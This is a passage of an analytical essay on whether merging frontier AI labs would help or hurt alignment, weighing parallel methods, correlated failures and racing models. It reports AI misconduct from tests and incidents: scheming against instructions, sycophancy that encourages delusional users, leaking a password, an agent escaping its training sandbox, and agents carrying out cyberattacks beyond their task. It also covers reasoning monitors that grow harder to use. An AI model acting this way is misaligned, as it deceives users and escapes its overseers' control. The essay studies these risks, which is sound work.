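| Google DeepMind | Human judgement with help from AI, such as debate | Judges with this help reward correct answers |
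| LawZero | A system that predicts and explains but has no goals | Training for prediction does not produce hidden goals |

The three companies all train a general-purpose agent by rewarding behaviour that a person or another model judges to be good. If sufficiently capable models learn to behave well only when someone is judging them, all three methods could fail. LawZero's method might still work, because Scientist AI would not learn by earning approval for its actions. This is the most distinctive of the four approaches, but LawZero has far less money and computing power than the companies.

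### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Both companies turned off some external safety filters so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had Claude models play the users in thousands of long simulated conversations and score the results. They found no model from either company egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most of the tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users or praising them too readily. In the worst cases, models encouraged users who seemed delusional.

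OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). On difficult factual questions, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and gave more false answers.

The companies differ most clearly on the factual questions, where their models erred in opposite directions. But this may be because Anthropic is more concerned about false answers and OpenAI about unhelpful ones. That would be a difference in values, which could exist even if both companies used identical methods.

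On several other tests, the models did not divide by company. Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was much closer to Claude Sonnet 4 than to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in its cooperation with misuse. In OpenAI's tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning turned on did poorly. If the companies' alignment methods were the main cause of these results, each company's models would probably be more alike.

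These comparisons are rough. Anthropic's testers ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6% of the conversations. The models are also more than a year old now.

The exercise is better evidence for having several organisations design tests. Bowman and colleagues write that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for tests, and OpenAI valued Anthropic's scenarios about unusual subjects such as whistleblowing. Anthropic expects joint exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising, and it sees more promise in companies publishing their test materials. This would make tests less work to run and easier to compare. But if every company relied on the same published tests, they could all miss the same flaw.

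Companies' own tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on those failures.

### What the companies share

A common-cause failure happens when several approaches fail at once because they share an assumption, a tool, a supplier or a model. Among shared tools, reading a model's written reasoning is probably the most likely to cause one. Current models write out steps before they answer, and a person or another model can check these steps for signs of bad intentions.

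OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning throughout its internal use of the model. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring systems. Anthropic also has tests that depend on written reasoning. Bowman and colleagues could not use them on OpenAI's models because they had no access to the private reasoning text. If written reasoning stopped being a good guide to what models do, both companies would lose the same safeguard.

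OpenAI already reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, even though Astra is better aligned on OpenAI's tests, and says that developers need ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning. A simpler limitation appeared in one of OpenAI's tests on Claude Opus 4, where a monitor that looked only for bad intentions would have found none. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified an attempt to extract a password and concluded that it should not respond, but its reply explained all this and included the password.

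People also move between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Singh reports that former OpenAI leaders more recently founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of Kitcher's model and later ones, attributes many of the benefits of dividing research to differences between the researchers. A new laboratory adds less diversity if its staff work as they did at their old one.

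But people also leave to do something different. According to Singh, The Economist counted 29 research start-ups founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, so most are not yet under pressure to adapt their methods to customers. The non-profit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence is working on safety mechanisms whose guarantees researchers could analyse before anyone uses the system. It is hard to say how many of the others have their own alignment approach, since only just over half of the 29 have published any code.

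Shared suppliers are a risk whatever methods the companies choose, because one contractor's mistake can affect several companies at once. A count of the companies would not reveal this risk. In 2026 several companies had incidents in which models under test took actions outside the test environment, and some of these incidents involved the same outside contractor. Faulty test arrangements don't prove that the companies' alignment methods share a flaw.

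### How much there is to lose

Similar methods would be less worrying if the companies had all converged on the best one. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that research fields reliably do this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe a "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt goals with too little merit. For decades researchers neglected deep learning, the basis of today's models, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which reason from rules that people supply. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be widely available.

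Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that AI researchers pursue many goals, and many paths to each of them. In practice, this would mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They argue that defining AGI better would not remove the conflict with pluralism, since people often want AGI as a goal precisely because it would unify the field.

They acknowledge that strong consensus may be crucial for some collective action, such as the response to climate change. A supporter of a joint project could say that stopping an AI race is another such case. This is a good argument for agreeing on how fast to develop AI, but governments could agree to slow down without agreeing on how to align the systems they eventually build.

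A merger of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would lose fewer than three independent approaches. Anthropic and OpenAI both train models on written standards and use some of the same kinds of checks, and DeepMind's work on debate still depends on rewarding what judges approve of. How many independent approaches the three companies represent depends on how likely their methods are to fail together. Outsiders may underestimate the differences, because companies publish much of their work on alignment testing late or not at all, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge.

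The companies' freedom to choose different approaches later may matter more than their current differences. If training on written standards fails, three companies with frontier models could try three different replacements. An exclusive project could try them too, but only if its leadership agreed to fund all three.

A ban on outside frontier training would reduce pluralism more if it also stopped LawZero and the new laboratories from testing their ideas on highly capable models. These groups are small, and most of their ideas will probably fail, but their ideas include those least likely to fail for the same reason as the large companies' approaches. An exclusive project that closed the three companies and gave these groups enough computing power might create more pluralism than exists today, provided that it could not later take the computing power back.

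## When several approaches are safer than one

Four developers with different alignment methods are safer than one if everybody would adopt the first method that works, and more dangerous if a single failure is enough for catastrophe. Nobody knows the real odds, so the probabilities used to work through these cases are only illustrative.

### If one working method is enough

Let p be the chance that any one method works, and n the number of methods. If the methods succeed or fail independently, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is

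1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, one method gives a 30% chance of success and four give 76%. The returns diminish quickly, with the second method adding 21 percentage points, the third 15 and the fourth 10.

Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that the US Air Force had most reason to fund several weapon designs at once when it wanted a large technical advance, when nobody knew which design was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. Alignment clearly meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only for methods that researchers can test on small models, because a method that needs its own frontier training run is very expensive to test.

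*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that it is worth paying for more attempts when each is unlikely to succeed and success would be very valuable. Its most famous example is the atomic bomb. The American authorities initially supported five ways of producing the material for the bomb and took four of them into production. In May 1942, each was expected to cost about $100 million. Experts' rankings of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges looked like one of the two best options in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant within a year. One government paid for all five methods, much as Kitcher's monarch would have done.

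### If one failure is enough

If every developer releases its own system and any failure is catastrophic, all n developers have to succeed. If each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. With p = 0.9, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% with one developer and 66% with four.

AI Impacts (2016) distinguishes "single best effort" problems from "weakest link" problems in its classification of goods that benefit the whole world. Deflecting an asteroid is a single best effort problem, because one country can do it on everyone's behalf. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, since one country that fails can reinfect the others.

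If any one developer's failure would be catastrophic, the least careful developer matters most. If three developers each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 86%. Adding a fourth developer with a 60% chance reduces this to 51%. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), developers who spend less on alignment may be able to scale up faster, so the least cautious people could end up with the most powerful systems. But it also notes that more responsible developers may have more resources and talent, which would work against this.

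A merger would remove the danger posed by a careless developer only if that developer joined and the merged project adopted the careful developers' standards. The careless developer may be the least willing to join.

### Whether a working method spreads in time

Which case applies depends on whether a working method spreads before the first dangerous release. The discoverer has to share the method, and other developers have to recognise that it works and adopt it. Adoption could be slow and expensive, especially if every other developer has to train a new model from scratch. The resulting model may also be less capable, a loss that alignment researchers call a safety tax.

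Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal and now runs the campaign group ControlAI, doubts that sharing would be enough. He wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that even if one brilliant scientist found a solution, only government intervention would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it.

Let s be the chance that a working method spreads in time, and suppose that otherwise every developer releases its own system, aligned or not. The chance of a good outcome with n developers is then

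s × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] + (1 − s) × pⁿ

Four independent developers do better than one if s is above about 0.39 when p = 0.3, or above about 0.71 when p = 0.9. When alignment is fairly easy, a single project would probably succeed anyway, so several developers are only worth the extra risk if a working method is very likely to spread.

These thresholds are too high if a developer notices that its method has failed and holds back, and too low if developers adopt a method that only appears to work.

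Bengio describes a third case, in which one of several laboratories creates a rogue AI but the others may have well-behaved AIs, at least as capable, that can keep it in check. Suppose three good systems can contain one bad one. If each developer succeeds independently with probability p = 0.9, the chance that at least three of four succeed is 0.95, slightly better than for a single developer. With p = 0.3 it is only 0.08, because there would usually be too few good systems.

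Bengio's argument also requires defence to be about as easy as attack, which may not be true of biological weapons, for instance. He also wants the laboratories to share their progress so that none gets far ahead, but the more they share, the more likely it is that the AIs meant to contain the rogue AI have the same flaw.

### The unilateralist's curse

Extra developers can add risk even if they are all careful and public-spirited. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who want to serve the common good and can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, one person who badly overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm.

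If each of N developers independently makes that mistake with probability p, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The same formula gives the chance that at least one finds a working method, with p as each developer's chance of success. Adding developers therefore makes both discoveries and mistakes more likely.

In one of the paper's examples, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value of the step is −1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. If the step is releasing a powerful model, then even with four well-meaning companies, at least one could release a model it shouldn't about half the time. Companies that stand to profit from the release will presumably do worse.

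People who know about the curse can demand stronger evidence before they act. Assuming the same errors, and true values that are as likely to be positive as negative, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two people should each act only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the original result depends on people naively trusting their own estimates. A rational person would notice that her decision to act matters only if everyone else has decided not to, which is evidence that she is wrong. Suppose fifteen people are considering a step that is in fact harmful, though beforehand it was as likely to be good as bad, and each person's judgement is right 75% of the time. If they all trust their own judgement, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them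 acts. By the essay's formulas, the chance of the step being taken falls to about 43% if they are rational but can't communicate, and to about 2% if they decide by majority vote.

Companies could hold such a vote on releases without merging, if they were willing to accept a result they disliked.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks existing institutions often keep the curse under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

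His example suggests treating alignment research differently from release. Many teams trying doubtful methods on well-contained models are like chemists with a long series of trials ahead of them, but many companies releasing powerful models without a common check are not. The curse is therefore a good argument for deciding together what to release, but a much weaker one for deciding together what to research.

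A joint project can also suffer from the reverse problem, in which any member can block a good step. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the UN Security Council. If nine governments could each veto an alignment method, and each independently had a 16% chance of misjudging a good one, at least one would block it 79% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, although successful mavericks may be easier to remember.

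### Approaches that fail together

All these figures assume that developers' errors are independent, but separate teams often make the same mistakes. Engineers have long hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions would fail independently.

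In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program then ran on a million test cases. Six never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the individual failure rates imply only about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently.

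The students made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. Programs from different universities also had failures in common. The program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one small program and may not extend to others. It is still a good reason not to assume that teams' mistakes are independent just because the teams have never spoken to each other.

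AI may make it much cheaper to try many approaches to alignment, but those approaches won't necessarily differ from one another. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have cut the cost of writing programs so much that people have begun experimenting again with many versions of the same program. If several developers asked the same model for alignment ideas, its blind spots could affect all their approaches.

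Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it can matter whether safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10% of the time, so ten protect no better than one. In an analysis they call exploratory, Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques and find that all but one rely on models generalising safely from their alignment training to new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, a system without goals that LawZero wants to build.

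A shared assumption of this kind is easy to add to the arithmetic. Let c be the chance that it is false, in which case every method fails. To keep each method's overall chance at p, each must succeed with probability p/(1 − c) when the assumption is true. The chance that at least one works is then

(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p/(1 − c))ⁿ]

If p = 0.3 and c = 0.5, each method succeeds with probability 0.6 when the assumption is true, so four methods all fail with probability 0.4⁴, or about 0.03. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.49, compared with 0.76 for four independent methods.

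The effective number of bets is the number of fully independent bets that would give the same chance of at least one success. For the four methods, it is the m for which 1 − 0.7ᵐ = 0.49, which is about 1.9.

| Number of developers | One success is enough, independent (p = 0.3) | One success is enough, shared assumption (p = 0.3, c = 0.5) | One failure is enough, independent (p = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
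| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

A fifth method that relied on the same assumption would raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point, and no number of such methods could raise it above 0.5. A fifth method that did not rely on the assumption would raise it from 0.49 to 0.64. Even if that method had only a 10% chance of working, the chance of success would rise to 0.54. Dung and Mai likewise conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others to a more reliable one that fails when they do.

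When every developer must succeed, shared assumptions help. If each of four developers has a 0.9 probability of success (p = 0.9) and there is a 5% chance that a shared assumption is false, all four succeed with probability 0.77, compared with 0.66 if they are independent. Their failures overlap more, which lowers the chance that at least one of them fails. Someone who expects every developer to release its own system therefore has some reason to want them all to use the same method, provided it is a good one.

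### How good a single project would have to be

Suppose one success is enough, and a merger replaces four developers with one project that uses one method. The project has to raise that method's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.49 to match the four developers with the shared assumption. If the four were fully independent, that chance would have to reach 0.76.

If the project still relies on the shared assumption, its chance of success can't exceed 0.5, even with more money and time and the best researchers in one place. To raise its chance from 0.3 to 0.49, it would have to succeed about 97% of the time when the assumption is true.

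Changing the method would be easier than perfecting it. If two independent methods each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%, so a joint project that really pursued both would do slightly better than the four developers. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects may be better placed than companies to pursue methods with a high safety tax, which include some of the least correlated methods.

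The target also falls if a working method might not spread in time. With the shared assumption and a 70% chance of spreading, the four developers' chance drops from 0.49 to 0.36. A merged project would then need to improve only modestly on 0.3.

If every developer must succeed, a merged project could be worse than each of the companies it replaced and still make the world safer. If four developers each have an independent 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 0.66, so the merged project would only have to do better than that. People who agree about how good the project would be at alignment may therefore still disagree about the merger, because they disagree about whether companies would adopt each other's solutions in time.

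### If alignment is easy, or impossible

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Having several independent approaches helps little at either end of that range.

If alignment is easy and each developer succeeds with probability p = 0.99, adding three developers to the first improves the odds by at most one percentage point if only one needs to succeed, but raises the risk of failure from 1% to about 4% if all of them do.

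Miotti is near the other end. He sees no technical solution in sight that would keep people in control of AI far more capable than they are, and wants an international ban on developing it. If he is right, p is close to zero for every present method, and so is the chance that any of four attempts would succeed. Replacing the four with one would lose little, but letting that one continue would still be unsafe.

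When one success is enough, going from one independent method to four helps most if each method's chance of success, p, is about 0.37. The chance that at least one method works then rises by 47 percentage points. At p = 0.3 it rises by 46, so that value is unusually favourable to diversity, and someone who thinks p is much higher or lower would expect a smaller gain.

Not knowing how hard alignment is also reduces the value of diversity, because it acts like a shared assumption. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, moderately hard or impossible, and that each method has a 99%, 30% or 0% chance of working in those cases. A single method then has a 43% chance of working overall. With four methods, the chance that at least one works is 59%, compared with 89% for four independent bets at 43% each. The difference arises because the methods mostly succeed together if alignment is easy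 and fail together if it is impossible.

But several approaches can show how hard the problem is, even if none of them works. In the earlier example, the shared assumption has a 50% chance of being false. That chance rises to 71% after one method fails and to about 97% after four fail. A government deciding whether to ban further development would learn much more from four failures than from one, as long as the failures happened in contained tests.

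Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government AGI project to keep assessing how hard alignment is. It could measure, for example, whether remedies for deception keep working as models get larger. A project that used only one method would struggle to tell whether bad results meant that alignment was very hard or that it had picked the wrong method.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Some methods are more promising than others. Suppose four independent methods have chances of success of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If all four are tried, the chance that at least one works is 0.59. A project that tried only one would have a 0.4 chance if it picked the best method, and about 0.19 on average if it picked at random. Merging therefore lowers the chance of success less if the leaders can identify the best method in advance, but the changing rankings of methods during the atomic bomb project suggest that this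 is difficult even for experts.

One method might prevent most dangerous behaviour and another might catch much of the rest, so a single developer could be safer using both than either alone. Dung and Mai think human feedback, training on written principles and some tools for editing a model's internal representations are fairly easy to combine with companies' current training methods. Scientist AI would need a new kind of design and training, and nobody has shown that it would fit into that process. A single frontier model can therefore combine the more similar methods fairly easily, but testing the most different ones may require separate models.

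The largest omission is learning over time, which could favour a single project. A project that can recognise a failed method before any harm is done can try another. Trying four independent methods in turn would give the same 76% chance as trying four at once. Later attempts could also benefit from earlier ones, and Scherer finds that this strengthens the case for trying methods in sequence. The case for trying them at the same time is stronger when teams learn from each other while they work.

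Scherer uses Nelson's 1961 example of developing a fighter aircraft to show how much time is lost by trying designs one after another. Building one prototype and then finishing the aircraft takes 58 months on average and costs $90 million. Building two prototypes at once and finishing the better one takes 51 months and costs $88 million. Scherer adds the option of building up to three prototypes, one after another, until a good one appears. This costs only $80 million but takes 66 months.

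Companies in a race may not have time to try methods one after another. An exclusive project that had really ended the race might have that time, which is a strong argument in its favour. But it would need people who still knew how to pursue the next method, and leaders willing to admit that the first had failed.

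## What a joint project offers, and whether it takes a merger to get it

A joint project could provide useful time to try alignment methods one after another, but only if it ended the race. Its supporters also expect gains from pooled resources and better security. If separate developers could get most of these gains by agreement, there would be little reason to give up their independent work on alignment.

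### Why more teams race harder

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

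A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means skill matters more compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by cutting precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety gives it a better chance of winning but a greater chance of disaster if it wins. These effects balance when

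s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With four teams it is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to 50% with four teams and to zero with two.

Only the product of e and n matters here, so halving the enmity between teams helps as much as halving their number. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, as well as by merging.

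More teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. Under the paper's formulas with e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% when μ = 6.

The model assumes that a team that takes every precaution can't fail, so disasters come only from haste. It leaves out the possibility that a careful team is mistaken about which method works, which is the reason to have several approaches to alignment. The model is therefore a good argument against racing, but a poor guide to how one project would compare with four developers when any of their methods might be wrong.

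Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects the race to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris summary (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

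### A common rule instead of a merger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares two arrangements in which AI labs remain separate, one where they race and one where they follow a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research endangers every lab, but the lab doing it bears only part of that danger and keeps the commercial advantage of arriving early. The common rule requires every lab to spend the same share of its computing power on this research, set at the level that maximises their joint payoff.

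| Arrangement | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule | 69 | 6% |

A single owner of all three labs would choose the pace that the common rule sets, because that pace maximises the labs' combined earnings. In this model, a merger therefore adds nothing if every lab obeys the rule.

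The percentages describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75% as the upper end of a range. How much slowing down helps also depends on how well safety research works. In the main scenario, a year of this research removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later level of capability. If the research achieved nothing, going slowly would only expose everyone to dangerous models for longer. A merged project that had picked the wrong alignment method would be closer to that case, even if it went slowly.

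One careful company can't replace a common rule. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. If a lab slows down only slightly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the commercial prize. With four similar labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than eight times what each lab would keep without winning it. Otherwise, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a company that convincingly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too.

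Companies might also restrain themselves without any rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when the risk is low and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When it is high, holding back is stable and constant racing is not. But if a firm can hide new capabilities until release, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

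In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams take more risks when they know more about each other. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when all capabilities become public. Each team chooses its precautions only once, so a leader that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting corners. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other repeatedly, which seems closer to what AI companies do.

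The similarity of the companies' technologies may also affect the race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it further. Releasing first is most valuable when both products are probably safe, because the early firm then takes customers from a real competitor. Products built on similar technologies are more likely to both be safe, so the firms have a stronger incentive to release early. If the same applies to alignment, companies with different methods would race a little less than companies that share a method. However, the paper assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, which may be impossible with a system that has escaped its developer's control.

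### What caution has cost so far

Constantin reports that OpenAI's pause in September 2026 came after one of its agents escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure, and it had a reason to emphasise the loss because it was arguing for shared standards at the time. The episode shows that a leading company will sometimes pause on its own. But OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and a company in that position will find each further pause harder to justify.

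In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for AI companies to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had changed his mind because of the growing use of AI to build its successors and an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

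Anthropic had long hoped for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Forethought's 2024 analysis of centralisation, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes how this could work. A company might publish safety research to look more responsible than its competitors, or build safer systems because customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

Competition for staff can have the same effect. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so, though this is his own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which leads other companies to race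 as well. He thinks that is a bad bargain if even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate.

Amodei hasn't abandoned competition on safety, but he no longer thinks it is enough at the current speed. His change of mind is a stronger argument for a common limit on speed than for a merger, because a merger would also end whatever competition on safety there is.

### One Western project and China

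Hadshar and Davidson expect that a single Western project would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. A merger should therefore be compared with separate companies under good regulation, and some companies already compete on safety.

The effect on China is even less clear. Combining Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would make it easier to slow down later. But the Chinese government might respond by merging its own developers or by trying to slow the Western project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project. And if its founders had justified it as a way to beat China, politicians would find it harder to pause when a pause mattered most.

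Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race with China. If they are right, the project's leaders would still face a competitor, but there would no longer be several Western companies trying different alignment methods under that pressure. A joint project that included China would avoid this race but would be much harder to negotiate.

### Pooled computing power

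Four companies that each train a similar frontier model pay for much of the same work four times. If they merged and trained only one such model, they could use the other three quarters of the computing power for experiments, such as training models of the same size with unusual alignment methods. This could be the best alignment argument for a joint project, since some methods achieve little until someone tries them at full scale.

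The project's founders might use the savings for something else, such as the much larger training runs MacAskill proposes. With ten times the computing power, a project could train ten models at the companies' scale, each aligned in a different way, or one model using ten times as much computation. MacAskill prefers larger runs because he wants the project to be decisively ahead, so that it can go slowly at crucial points. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and he would accept getting AGI sooner to make that possible.

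Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much extra time could help. A common rule that delays the labs by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. But gaining that year takes a deep cut in research. If the labs cut their research share from 50% to 25%, the period lengthens only from 18 months to about 22, because growth in their computing power makes up much of the difference.

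A lead over China doesn't require a merger. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and to protect American models better against theft. Both measures could lengthen the lead while the companies stayed separate. The companies would still need some agreement to stop them from using the lead to overtake one another.

Cost is a stronger reason to merge. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would be too much for most companies and many governments. Hadshar and Davidson accept that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but doubt that only one will remain. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments could also make training easier for several companies by promising to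 buy chips in advance or by commissioning power plants, both of which MacAskill suggests for his project.

A large project could lose the advantages it gained by merging. MacAskill worries that bureaucracy might make an international project fall behind, or lead to mistakes through which people lose control of AI. If the project fell behind, it would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time. And if the merger slowed innovation in alignment, the project would make less progress in each year of safety research, even if it had more time.

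A joint project could let many more safety researchers work with the strongest models, although its own security rules might prevent this. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would encrypt its model weights, if this proves technically feasible, and give each founding member a part. Decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. This would protect the model from seizure by a government, but outside researchers who needed the weights would need the same agreement. Separate companies can give researchers access whenever they choose, and governments could require them to.

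### Security and power

Security matters for alignment because anyone who steals a model's weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The original developer's careful work would then do little to make the stolen copy safe.

Hadshar and Davidson think that, all else being equal, a single project would be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money, and probably the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target and might face more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced.

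Suppose each of four companies has an independent 10% chance of having its best model stolen. The chance that at least one of them loses its model is 34%. A single project could have a 30% chance of theft, three times that of any one company, and still be slightly safer than all four together. But thieves would get a more capable model from the single project, so this small advantage might not be worth having.

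Governments can improve security without merging AI projects. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the American government couldn't protect several companies, or set high standards and leave the companies to meet them. They admit that they are not security experts and that their overall judgement could be wrong, for example because good enough security might only be possible in a single project.

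Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralising mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor skilled enough to notice if someone secretly trained the project's systems to be loyal to a small group. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world. They doubt that any checks on the project would still work once it became very powerful.

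They hold this view partly because they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They recognise that if the chance were high enough, it could outweigh the risk from concentrated power. MacAskill tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion about an international project, partly because several governments could keep any one of them from taking control.

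### Agreements between separate companies

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 for shared limits on superintelligence would leave AI companies separate and competing. The companies would raise the limits as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and their standards would have to allow for different technical approaches.

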